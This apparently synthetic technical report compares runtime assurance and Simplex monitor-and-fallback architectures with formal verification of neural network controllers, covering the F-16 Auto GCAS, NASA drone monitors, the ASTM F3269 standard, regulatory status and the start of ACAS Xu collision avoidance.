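# Runtime assurance and Simplex architectures as rivals to verified AI controllers

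## Two ways to make a learned controller safe

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands. For example, it might read an aircraft's altitude and speed and move the elevator. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as equations and rules. A learned controller is trained on data instead, and is usually a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training. Learned controllers can outperform hand-written ones, particularly where the input is a camera image or the physics is hard to write down. But it is hard to show that they are safe enough for a passenger aircraft, a car or a medical pump.

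Engineers can make a learned controller safe in two broad ways. They can prove mathematically that the controller itself behaves safely, which makes it a verified learned controller. Or they can leave it unproven and add a monitor that hands control to a simpler, better understood controller when the system gets close to danger. Engineers call the second approach runtime assurance. Its original form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Runtime assurance now has an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, and appears to be cheaper than proof.

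### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Conventional flight software is certified against requirements. The developer writes down what the software must do, breaks each requirement into smaller ones, and traces the code back to them. How much of this work the rules require depends on the design assurance level, which is based on how serious a failure of the component would be. Under DO-178, the software standard for aircraft, Level A is the strictest. The last step, tracing code to requirements, fails for a neural network. Its code is a short program that multiplies and adds, while its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of trained numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Even an inspector who read all of these numbers might not be able to tell how the aircraft would behave in a crosswind.

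Testing cannot fill the gap by itself. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion flight hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites this standard as a main barrier to autonomous control. If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a failure-free test must run until that chance falls to 5%, or about three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need some 340 years, and retraining the network would in principle restart the count. Simulators run faster than real time, but their results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate.

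Neural networks also fail in ways that make past performance a poor guide. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note that networks can fail when conditions differ from the training data, or when small malicious changes to the input, which no human would notice, produce a confident wrong output. They also describe a less familiar timing problem. The hardware and software that run neural networks are designed for good average speed, so an individual answer can arrive late, and in a fast control loop a late command can be as bad as a wrong one.

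The remaining option is to analyse the network mathematically, which is much harder for large networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal verification (mathematical proof about a program's behaviour) still has severe scaling problems when applied directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers now build into vehicles and robots. The paper also identifies the specification, the precise statement of what counts as safe, as an obstacle. Nobody has a complete specification for city driving.

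### The Simplex architecture

Sha's work in the 1990s addressed software upgrades, not neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a minor change to the control software that would improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process. Plants and weapons systems ran on outdated software because any new version might contain a bug.

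The standard defence against failure, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, made matters worse. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output has the majority. Sha and colleagues replaced the vote on outputs with a check on the physical system. The new controller could issue any command as long as the machine stayed within stated safety limits, and a trusted "safety unit" would take over if it did not. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. They invited audiences to put bugs into the control program while it ran, and the pendulum stayed up. Three years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied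 the architecture to a vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors.

Sha made the general case in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article in *IEEE Software*. Foo's slides of the same title explain the argument with a small model, in which a program's reliability falls with its complexity and rises with the effort put into it, roughly as R = e^(−C/E). Suppose the program has complexity 1 and ten units of effort are available. One team using all ten units reaches a reliability of about 0.90. If three teams split the effort and let their programs vote, each program reaches only 0.74, and the majority is right about 83% of the time, even on the generous assumption that their mistakes are independent. Sha concluded that diversity in itself does little for reliability, and that what helps is a simple, reliable core that can guarantee the critical functions, leaving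 the complex software to supply everything else. The article already placed neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that belong on the complex side.

A Simplex system has a complex controller (here, the learned one), a fallback controller and a monitor. Many times a second, sensors measure the machine's state, meaning its position, speed and whatever else determines what it can do next, and the learned controller computes a command. The monitor then works out where that command could take the machine before the next check, and whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there. If so, the command goes to the motors or brakes. Otherwise, the fallback's command replaces it.

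The scheme is practical mainly because, under this rule, the monitor does not have to determine whether a command is good. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares this to sorting a list. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify is safe to use if a small checker confirms that its output is in order and a slow, proven program is in reserve. Control often has no equivalent check on the output, because nobody can tell from a single steering command whether it was right. But an engineer can tell whether the fallback could still recover from the resulting state, and Sha's rule leaves the complex controller in charge as long as it could.

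Control must also return to the learned controller at some point. In "latched" designs, the fallback stays in charge until a stated condition holds, such as a complete stop or a human reset. Others give control back as soon as the machine is safe again. Nesti and colleagues warn that two controllers taking turns can destabilise a machine that either could handle alone. A common remedy is to return control only when the machine is well inside the takeover threshold, so that the system does not switch rapidly back and forth. Other runtime assurance designs change the learned controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe, instead of switching controllers.

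The best-known practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new, sophisticated software designed to fly efficiently in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller used control laws from the older Boeing 747, which by Sha's account had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller was in use, the aircraft was to stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Both controllers were conventional software, so the 777 supports the principle but provides little evidence about neural networks.

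Engineers have to verify much less than the whole of such a system. According to Sha, they must ensure that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple components, that those components run on time, and that they work correctly whatever else has failed. Nesti and colleagues met the first condition by running the neural network and the safety functions as isolated virtual machines on one chip. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover, and in both cases the fallback prevented faults that the network would have caused.

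Runtime assurance offers AI developers its long-standing benefit of safe upgrades. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that developers don't have to redo it when they change that controller. A company that retrains its network every month could keep the same proof. The main controller can also be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, fitted less than two years before, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not to replace it, a condition that enthusiasts tend to leave out.

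### Recoverable states

Safety depends on when the monitor switches to the fallback controller. Engineers begin with the set of allowed states, those in which nothing bad has happened yet. For a car approaching a wall, these are all the positions short of the wall. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in an allowed state, but no controller can save it. A recoverable state is one from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Let A be the set of allowed states and φ(t; x) the system's state after the fallback has run for t seconds, starting from x. Then x is recoverable if φ(t; x) lies in A for every t ≥ 0. The monitor has to act at the edge of the recoverable states, which can be far inside the edge of the allowed ones.

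Sha's method finds a recoverable region in advance. The designer looks for a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives each state a number that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. All states below a given value form a region (an ellipsoid, in the simplest case) that the machine cannot leave under the fallback, and the designer picks the largest such region that fits inside the allowed states. Nesti and colleagues did this for their pendulum. The calculation becomes intractable for complicated machines, and it tends to leave out many recoverable states. The alternative is to simulate the fallback's manoeuvre at each check and see whether it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) extends this approach by replacing the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation.

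For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the fallback must start braking at a larger gap because the car can move closer and speed up between checks.

It is too late. The monitor must assume the worst that the learned controller could do before the next check, which is to accelerate at full power. In 0.1 seconds the car would cover 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs 41.2 m to stop. The fallback must therefore take over when the gap falls below about 43 m. With a threshold of 40 m, a car 40.5 m from the obstacle would pass the check, accelerate, and then hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s despite full braking. In general, for speed v, check interval τ, possible acceleration a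 and braking b, the threshold is

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

A more cautious assumption about any of these terms raises the threshold. If the monitor checks only every half second, the threshold rises to about 57 m. The braking term matters most. If the engineers can justify assuming only 3 m/s² of braking instead of 5 m/s², because the road may be wet or the tyres worn, the threshold becomes about 71 m.

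Suppose a learned controller drives well, starting to brake 55 m from the obstacle at a steady 4 m/s² and stopping 5 m short of it. A monitor designed for strong brakes never intervenes, but one designed for braking at 3 m/s² takes over at 71 m, before the learned controller has started to brake, although on a dry road nothing would have gone wrong. A system that makes many such needless interventions loses much of the performance that was the reason for buying a learned controller. Sha expected the problem to be small, because designers tune the fallback for the widest possible region of stability and the complex controller for performance, so the fallback's region should usually be larger. That seems right for a laboratory pendulum, but less obviously so where engineers must assume bad brakes or where the fallback is a crude emergency stop.

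### Three meanings of "verified"

Suppliers and researchers attach the word "verified" to claims of very different strength, and the same car can illustrate them.

The weakest claim concerns the network's outputs alone. An analyst might prove that for every gap under 43 m and every speed above 20 m/s, the network commands braking. Unlike testing, the proof covers every input in that range. It does not show whether the braking is hard enough, or whether the car is already going too fast to stop when the gap reaches 43 m. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that proven properties of a model give practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the system around it.

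A closed-loop proof covers the controller and the physical system acting together over time. For example, it might show that a car under the network's control will stop before an obstacle if it starts at least 60 m away and at no more than 20 m/s. This is the strong sense of a verified learned controller. It is also much harder to obtain, because the analyst has to follow every possible command through the physics at each step while small uncertainties build up. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) still describes safety verification as a fundamental challenge when the surroundings include time delays and physical effects that the model leaves out.

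The remaining claim is that a proven monitor makes the whole system safe, so the car stops before the obstacle whatever the network commands. The proof covers the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them, and it holds however well or badly the network performs. A manufacturer can truthfully call such a car verified even though nobody has proved anything about the AI inside.

A closed-loop proof and a proven monitor share more weaknesses than their advocates usually admit. Both depend on a model of the physics. On an icy road where the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², the car needs 103 m to stop from 20.3 m/s, so the monitor that waits until the gap is 43 m before braking fails, and so does a network whose proof assumed dry tarmac. Both also depend on an accurate measurement of the gap. If a second neural network estimates it from a camera image, the monitor relies on an unproven component,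 and a proof that takes the distance as given does not cover the estimation error. Runtime assurance removes the need to analyse the learned controller, but it still requires a specification, trustworthy sensing and a fallback that works.

### The question for the market

Demand for verified learned controllers depends partly on how much of the safety-critical market runtime assurance takes. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for a proof about the network if a monitor and a simple fallback controller already satisfy the regulator. It has more reason if they don't, or if they do so only by reducing performance too much.

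The engineers who build such systems mostly favor runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that it was emerging as the dominant way of enforcing safety in real autonomous systems, but their evidence was a list of applications, from aircraft to walking robots, rather than a count of certified products. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) starts from the premise that formally verifying all control software is often impractical. But Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis written under Sha, observed that developers had struggled to use Simplex because nobody had made clear which problems it solves.

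Better evidence would come from what regulators accept and what companies ship. It matters whether a standard allows a monitor to replace assurance of the learned component, and at what design assurance level. Products on sale are stronger evidence than prototypes, especially when a company could have used a monitor but paid for a proof anyway. Accidents are also relevant, particularly those in which the fallback worked as designed and someone was still hurt. Verified learned controllers are most promising where no simple safe manoeuvre exists, or where the recoverable region is so small that the monitor would rarely leave the learned controller in control.

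## ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for runtime assurance

ASTM International publishes voluntary technical standards, and its committee F38 covers unmanned aircraft. The committee's standard F3269 sets out how to apply runtime assurance to aircraft components that have not gone through aviation's usual checks. The design derives from the F-16 system that saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016.

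### The F-16's ground collision system

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the Air Force had a working system for avoiding ground collisions by the early 1990s but halted the programme because of what its accident data seemed to show. Pete Mapes, a colonel and physician who reviewed the matter in 2003, found the earlier study unusable because it didn't relate accidents to hours flown. When he added flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. The programme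 resumed, and Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, announced that the Air Force would begin installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, that autumn.

Hook and Skoog describe how such a system works in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. Sensors measure the aircraft's motion and the state of the air. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre, allowing for the aircraft's capabilities and for errors in the prediction. It also scans a stored terrain map and reduces the ground ahead to a simplified profile. It then compares the escape path with this profile to calculate how much time remains before an escape would pass too close to the ground. When the time runs out, the F-16 rolls its wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot regains control once the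 aircraft is on a safe path.

A rough calculation shows why the system works from time and not from a fixed height. Suppose an F-16 is flying at v = 250 m/s and needs one second to roll upright. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path once gravity is subtracted, so the aircraft pulls out along an arc of radius r = v²/(4g), or about 1,590 m. In a dive at angle γ, the height it loses is

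(v sin γ × 1 s) + r(1 − cos γ).

That is about 28 m in a 5° descent, 340 m in a 30° dive and 1,000 m in a 60° dive. A system that always acted at 1,000 m would protect the pilot in all three cases but make low flying impossible, and one that always acted at 28 m would act too late in a steep dive. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes relying on calculated time to impact as a departure from previous systems.

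Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so avoiding needless interventions was a central design problem. Airman Magazine lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Doing no harm means that the system may not put the aircraft out of control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. Not interfering means staying in the background while the pilot flies low-level missions, attacks ground targets or flies in close formation. The order makes sense because a system that seized the controls during a low attack could cause an accident itself. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, so it would save few of them if they came to distrust it. However, waiting until the last moment to intervene leaves little margin for errors in the map or the predicted path.

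The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners tested Auto GCAS on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of in-service saves since September 2014 as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, gave the company's count as at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). The US Navy is also set to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

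By either count, the system has saved more pilots than the ten the Air Force once expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service life. Individual cases can be persuasive because a cockpit recording shows the dive and the recovery. But as a measure of reliability, a count of saves has the same flaw Mapes found in the earlier accident study. It has no denominator, and it doesn't show how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

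Auto GCAS protects human pilots and involves no learned controller. When ASTM's committee later used a ground collision system as its leading example, it listed the pilot as the "unassured function" and explained that a licence does not fully cover the ways people fail. This is a fair use of the architecture, but pilots and neural networks fail differently. A trained pilot rarely flies at the ground by mistake, so the monitor rarely has to intervene. A neural network could make the same mistake every time the same conditions arose, on every aircraft that carried it. The F-16's record is good evidence that a monitor and a simple fallback can work in service for a decade, but much weaker evidence of how often they would have to rescue a learned controller.

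### NASA's drone architecture

Between 2012 and 2017, NASA researchers restructured the fighter software so that engineers could adapt it to other aircraft. They also began working with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, on versions for private aircraft and small drones. A drone without a pilot needs protection from other hazards besides hitting the ground. Hook and Skoog describe functions that kept the drone inside a permitted area, or geofence, and chose where to come down in an emergency.

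The researchers gave each hazard its own monitor, arguing that several simple monitors were more robust and easier to verify than a single complex one. But monitors can make conflicting requests. If a drone with a failing engine is near the edge of its geofence, for example, the landing function may request a course to an empty field on the far side while the geofence monitor requests a turn back. NASA's design sends such conflicts to a component called the "Moral Compass", which compares the consequences attached to each request and selects the most serious. Its rules set out when safety takes priority over the mission and when human life takes priority over the drone.

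NASA called the result the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture. A monitor could now request a manoeuvre instead of flying the aircraft directly, and a separate component would translate the request into commands for an existing autopilot. Engineers therefore didn't need to write a new trusted flight controller for each drone. The version for the HQ-90, a drone that weighs up to 115 pounds and can fly for 12 hours, kept a radio link for a human safety pilot.

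Hook and Skoog write that the FAA greeted this work as "the golden ring for certifying autonomy" and that ASTM formed a working group to turn the concept into a standard.

### From the 2017 edition to the 2021 revision

ASTM intended the nine-page first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), for functions that would take an unreasonable effort to certify conventionally. It advised manufacturers to keep the fallback's commands as simple as practicable and to minimise false alarms, which undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient. If the fallback stepped in repeatedly during one mission, the manufacturer was to consider whether the main function was working properly.

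ASTM rewrote the standard after feedback from industry and regulators. George Wilber of Boeing chaired the new working group, which included contributors from the FAA, GE Aviation, the German Aerospace Center and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Kerianne Hobbs, lead author of the Hobbs et al. survey, also contributed. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the group's reasoning in the paper *ASTM F3269* while the text was still going through ASTM's ballot. The committee approved the standard in July 2021 and published it that November as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

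The new edition of ASTM F3269 dropped the words "flight" and "unmanned" from its title. ASTM still wrote it with drones in mind, but it allows for use on parts of crewed aircraft and on ground systems. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that engineers could apply the method to an engine or to software that combines sensor readings, as well as to a flight controller. The monitor may now check the main function's output, whereas in the 2017 design it checked only the state of the aircraft. The new edition also added a procedure for working out where the protection applies, and rules for systems with several monitors.

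ASTM's marked-up comparison of the editions shows that the committee deleted the advice to keep the fallback's commands simple, and the main text of the 2021 edition has no equivalent. The change fits poorly with Sha's original reason for trusting the fallback, which was its simplicity. The 2021 edition relies instead on the fallback having been developed with enough rigour. A complicated fallback could meet that requirement in principle, but it would take more work.

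### Components and safe boundaries

ASTM calls the unproven component the "complex function". It can be a neural network, a car part with no aviation paperwork, or software whose source code is unavailable. The four components around it must be trusted: the monitor, the "recovery function" (ASTM's name for the fallback controller), a switch that carries out the monitor's decisions, and an input manager that checks incoming data. If a system has several fallbacks, the monitor needs a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one with the least risky outcome.

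The designer sets two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", encloses the allowed states, and ASTM counts any crossing of it as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system. The inner one is the threshold at which the fallback takes over. The fallback either brings the aircraft back inside the threshold or keeps it between the two boundaries. For a drone in a geofence, the outer boundary might be the fence and the inner one a line some distance inside it.

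Both boundaries can move with conditions. The F-16's must, because the safe height depends on the dive. The designer has to account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery, including the time taken to process the data, reach a decision, start the fallback and complete the manoeuvre. ASTM recommends extra margin where the boundaries move, because the system has to keep recalculating them and may do so imprecisely.

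The 2021 edition then asks where the protection works at all. For each fallback, the designer finds the set of operating points at which analysis done in advance shows that it can keep the aircraft safe. For each monitor, the designer finds the points at which it can reliably detect misbehaviour. If the sets for the fallbacks are F₁, F₂ and so on, and those for the monitors are M₁, M₂ and so on, the coverage of the system is

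(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

In words, a point is covered if at least one fallback and at least one monitor work there.

For example, a drone's owner might want to fly it at any height up to 150 m. One fallback is a parachute, which needs at least 40 m to open. Another is an automatic landing, which works only below 20 m. The monitor depends on an altimeter that is reliable up to 120 m. The coverage is therefore 0 to 20 m and 40 to 120 m. The owner can give up the top 30 m, but the drone has to pass through the gap between 20 and 40 m on every flight. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage, so the owner needs a parachute that opens faster, a landing system that works from higher up, or another fallback for the gap.

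Taken literally, the formula is slightly too permissive, because a point could satisfy it with a monitor that detects only drift out of the permitted area and a fallback that corrects only a steep dive. Nagarajan and colleagues give the stricter condition that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable fallback.

### How rigorous the trusted parts must be

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes five design assurance levels, A to E, which correspond in order to failures that are catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or of no safety effect. The level required also depends on the type of aircraft. The FAA suggests that Level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

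ASTM requires the monitor, fallback, switch and input manager to reach the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. It advises designers to base that assessment on the hazards a failure of the complex function would create. Nagarajan and colleagues write that if the complex function would have needed Level A, the components that guard it need Level A too. Runtime assurance therefore moves the most demanding work from the neural network to the components around it, and saves money only if those components are much easier to assure.

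That was plainly so for the F-16, whose fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up. It also applied to the German Aerospace Center's study of low-flying cargo drones, one of the standard's worked examples. If a drone breaks its geofence, the fallback ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. When a learned controller is landing an airliner, ending the flight that way would endanger the passengers, so the fallback has to keep flying and may have to find the runway and land. The developer must then build a Level A system that does nearly the same job as the neural network, and may reasonably ask why the aircraft needs the network.

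Testing alone would not show that the monitor and fallback are reliable enough either. The F-16 tests had no failures in 1,670 recoveries, which supports a failure rate below about one in 560 at 95% confidence, provided the test dives resembled real ones. If a learned controller needed rescuing once every 10,000 flight hours, a system known only to be that reliable could allow a crash about every 5.6 million hours, far short of the billion hours expected in commercial aviation. The remaining confidence has to come from careful development and analysis.

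ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the traditional practice of establishing each component's safety before it flies. Runtime assurance replaces that practice only for the complex function. The designer still has to assure the trusted components and calculate coverage in advance. None of the edition's 32 numbered requirements sets a minimum quality for the complex function. ASTM only recommends that designers make it work properly and not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design. A company could therefore meet every mandatory requirement with a bad neural network and a monitor that often intervenes.

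Manufacturers can also combine the approaches. Nagarajan and colleagues draw on earlier work on autopilots for small aircraft, which found that engineers need not treat the complex function as a complete black box and can claim partial credit for any assurance they have already done on it. A proof about a learned controller might count for partial credit even when a monitor is present, though the 2021 edition has no scale for how much.

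### What the standard leaves open

The largest gap is trust in the sensors. The monitor and fallback may use only assured data, which the input manager must supply. ASTM requires two kinds of check. One removes malformed or impossible values, such as a compass heading of 500 degrees. The other tests whether readings are consistent with one another and with known models of how they should behave. ASTM also suggests combining readings from several poor sensors to get a better measurement.

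These checks suit simple instruments. They are less useful when a neural network estimates from a camera image that the runway is 800 m ahead and it is really 500 m. Both distances are plausible, and if the network's error is constant, successive estimates will still match the aircraft's motion. An independent instrument would expose the error, but engineers often use cameras and neural networks because they don't have one. The F-16 avoids the problem by using satellite positioning and a stored map. This works for hills because they don't move, but a stored map can't track other aircraft, people or vehicles.

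The rules on needless interventions are looser in F3269 than they were on the F-16. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the designer choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the controllers. It leaves the acceptable rate to the specification of the aircraft or larger system. Making these only recommendations is reasonable in a safety standard, since a drone that keeps returning to hover is safe. But a buyer could still get a compliant system that runs mostly on its fallback.

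ASTM F3269 is also ambiguous about using a human as the fallback. It allows this, but requires the fallback to be assured and available when needed, and its own ground collision example starts from the observation that even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the human safety pilot as the usual catch-all fallback in flight tests of autonomous vehicles, including tests of an experimental aircraft with a neural network controller. Flight tests are a special case because an alert expert is on duty for a short time. The FAA specialist Mike Vukas contributed a more cautious example, a machine-learning autopilot in which an automatic fallback acts first and the pilot is a second backup.

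F3269 also does not cover how hardware and software fit together, and it provides no guarantees for an aircraft outside the calculated coverage. The designer must decide how to compute the boundaries and how to resolve conflicts between monitors. Two companies could both follow the standard and produce systems of very different quality, so a regulator would still have to examine each system.

### Its standing in late 2026

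The 2021 edition appears to be current. ASTM listed it as active in March 2026, and a June 2026 catalogue entry from GlobalSpec, a standards seller, showed no later edition.

The legal weight of ASTM F3269 is unclear. Following an ASTM standard is voluntary unless a regulator accepts it as a "means of compliance", an agreed way of showing that an aircraft meets the rules. In the 2017 edition, the committee predicted that this would happen for unmanned aircraft. In 2021 it replaced that prediction with a vaguer statement that it expected the standard to "provide a means to accept" functions that had been hard to certify. It also noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

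The FAA does not appear to have published a general acceptance of F3269 for any class of aircraft. It may have accepted the method in individual cases, because it handles AI on aircraft through project-specific issue papers. FAA staff also helped write the standard, although that does not bind the agency. In its roadmap, published three years after the revised F3269, the FAA promises to use industry standards where appropriate and observes that "the industry lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI." This suggests that the FAA did not regard the standard as a complete solution.

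Two positions in the FAA's roadmap could also make runtime assurance less appealing. First, the FAA expects every new version of a learned system to go through safety assurance, whereas ASTM presents upgrades with little further approval as a major benefit of runtime assurance. If the FAA applied its policy in full to a network behind a monitor, much of that benefit would disappear. Second, the roadmap separates systems whose training ends before flight from those that keep learning in flight, and treats the assurance of the latter as a research topic. The 2021 edition of F3269 includes an autopilot of this second kind among its examples.

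It is also unclear whether the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts F3269 by name. Drones are the most natural place for acceptance to start in Europe. For medium-risk operations, EASA uses a risk assessment to match the requirements on the aircraft to the mission, and Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a monitor can support the safety case by enforcing limits on height, speed and area. A small drone over empty farmland may need far less assurance than a certified aircraft. But credit for containing the drone is far from approval of any neural network flying it.

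There is no clear example of a certified product whose learned controller depends on F3269. The drafters' examples are a military system for human pilots, a proposed autopilot, an experimental aircraft and a feasibility study. These show that engineers can build the architecture in varied forms, but none shows a civil regulator approving a learned controller because it had a monitor.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government research report published in June 2026, is similarly cautious. It assesses runtime assurance as one of several ways to reduce risk and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The project ended in September 2024, so the report is better evidence of what was missing then than of the situation now.

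### Assuring the learned component itself

Regulators and manufacturers are also working on how to assure the neural network itself, a problem that F3269 avoids. The FAA suggests that engineers may need to replace the conventional chain from requirements to code with formal methods and testing tools, a new framework for tracing and validating AI software, and extensive stress tests of the component. They would then test the system and the whole aircraft.

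In Europe, EASA began studying design assurance for neural networks with Daedalean, a company that develops them for aircraft. Their first project produced a report in March 2020, and a second ran until May 2021. In November 2025, EASA issued its first formal regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. Manufacturers can see from it what EASA is likely to require, but they cannot certify an aircraft against it until EASA adopts a final version.

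The corresponding industry standard has been slow to arrive. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main task is to write a standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's August 2025 progress report to the FAA, lists a statement of concerns published in April 2021 and a taxonomy published in December 2024, but does not list the standard itself among the committee's publications.

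F3269 took far less time, largely because it did not require agreement on what makes a neural network trustworthy. A drone company that wants to use a learned controller can design to F3269 now and try to persuade the regulator, whereas a company that wants certification credit for the network itself has had to negotiate without a finished standard.

Assuring the network is most attractive where a monitor has little to work with. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives the example of perceiving the surroundings in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily do. If no conventional system can do this, it is hard to build a trusted one that checks the network's answer. The paper describes machine learning in safety-critical aircraft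 systems as yet to be fielded.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report, Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE have tried to work through a case at the highest assurance level, a neural network that helps line an aircraft up with the runway. They use a framework called Overarching Properties, which replaces a fixed list of development steps with a structured argument. Broadly, the applicant must show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The applicant must state the premises behind each claim and provide evidence for them, including evidence about how the network was trained.

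Such an argument addresses the learned component itself and could cover functions that have no simple fallback. It can also fail in more ways, because an assessor must judge whether the training data were representative and whether the foreseeable conditions include everything the aircraft will meet. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical across different levels of criticality, and their case study is a motivating example rather than an approved product.

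An assured network would not necessarily be a verified learned controller, meaning one with a closed-loop proof. A manufacturer might satisfy an assessor with good training data, many tests and a well-documented process, and use mathematical proof for only a few properties or none. Suppliers of fully verified AI may therefore face competition from this route as well as from runtime assurance. Their best prospects in aviation are at Levels A and B, where it is hard to get enough evidence from tests and a fallback may be as hard to build as the learned controller. However, the FAA intends to gain experience with AI in low-risk functions before moving to critical ones, so the market for functions that most need proof is likely to open last.

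## Aircraft collision avoidance: neural networks both verified and monitored

Collision avoidance for drones is a rare case in which researchers have tried both to prove a neural network safe and to monitor an unproven one at runtime. Most of the work concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone when to turn away from another aircraft. ACAS Xu suits both approaches because it has only seven inputs, its purpose is easy to state, and its designers already had a version that worked without AI.

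### A large table and 45 small networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an imminent collision. ACAS X is the family of systems meant to replace it, and ACAS Xu is the version for drones. To generate its rules, the designers divided the possible encounters between two aircraft into a grid, estimated how each encounter might develop, and set penalties for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards to score every action at every grid point.

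The result is a table of scores. Once a second, the drone's computer looks up the current encounter using the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then picks the best-scoring of five advisories. Two are "weak" turns, left or right at 1.5° per second, two are "strong" turns at 3° per second, and the fifth, "clear of conflict", leaves the drone free to continue.

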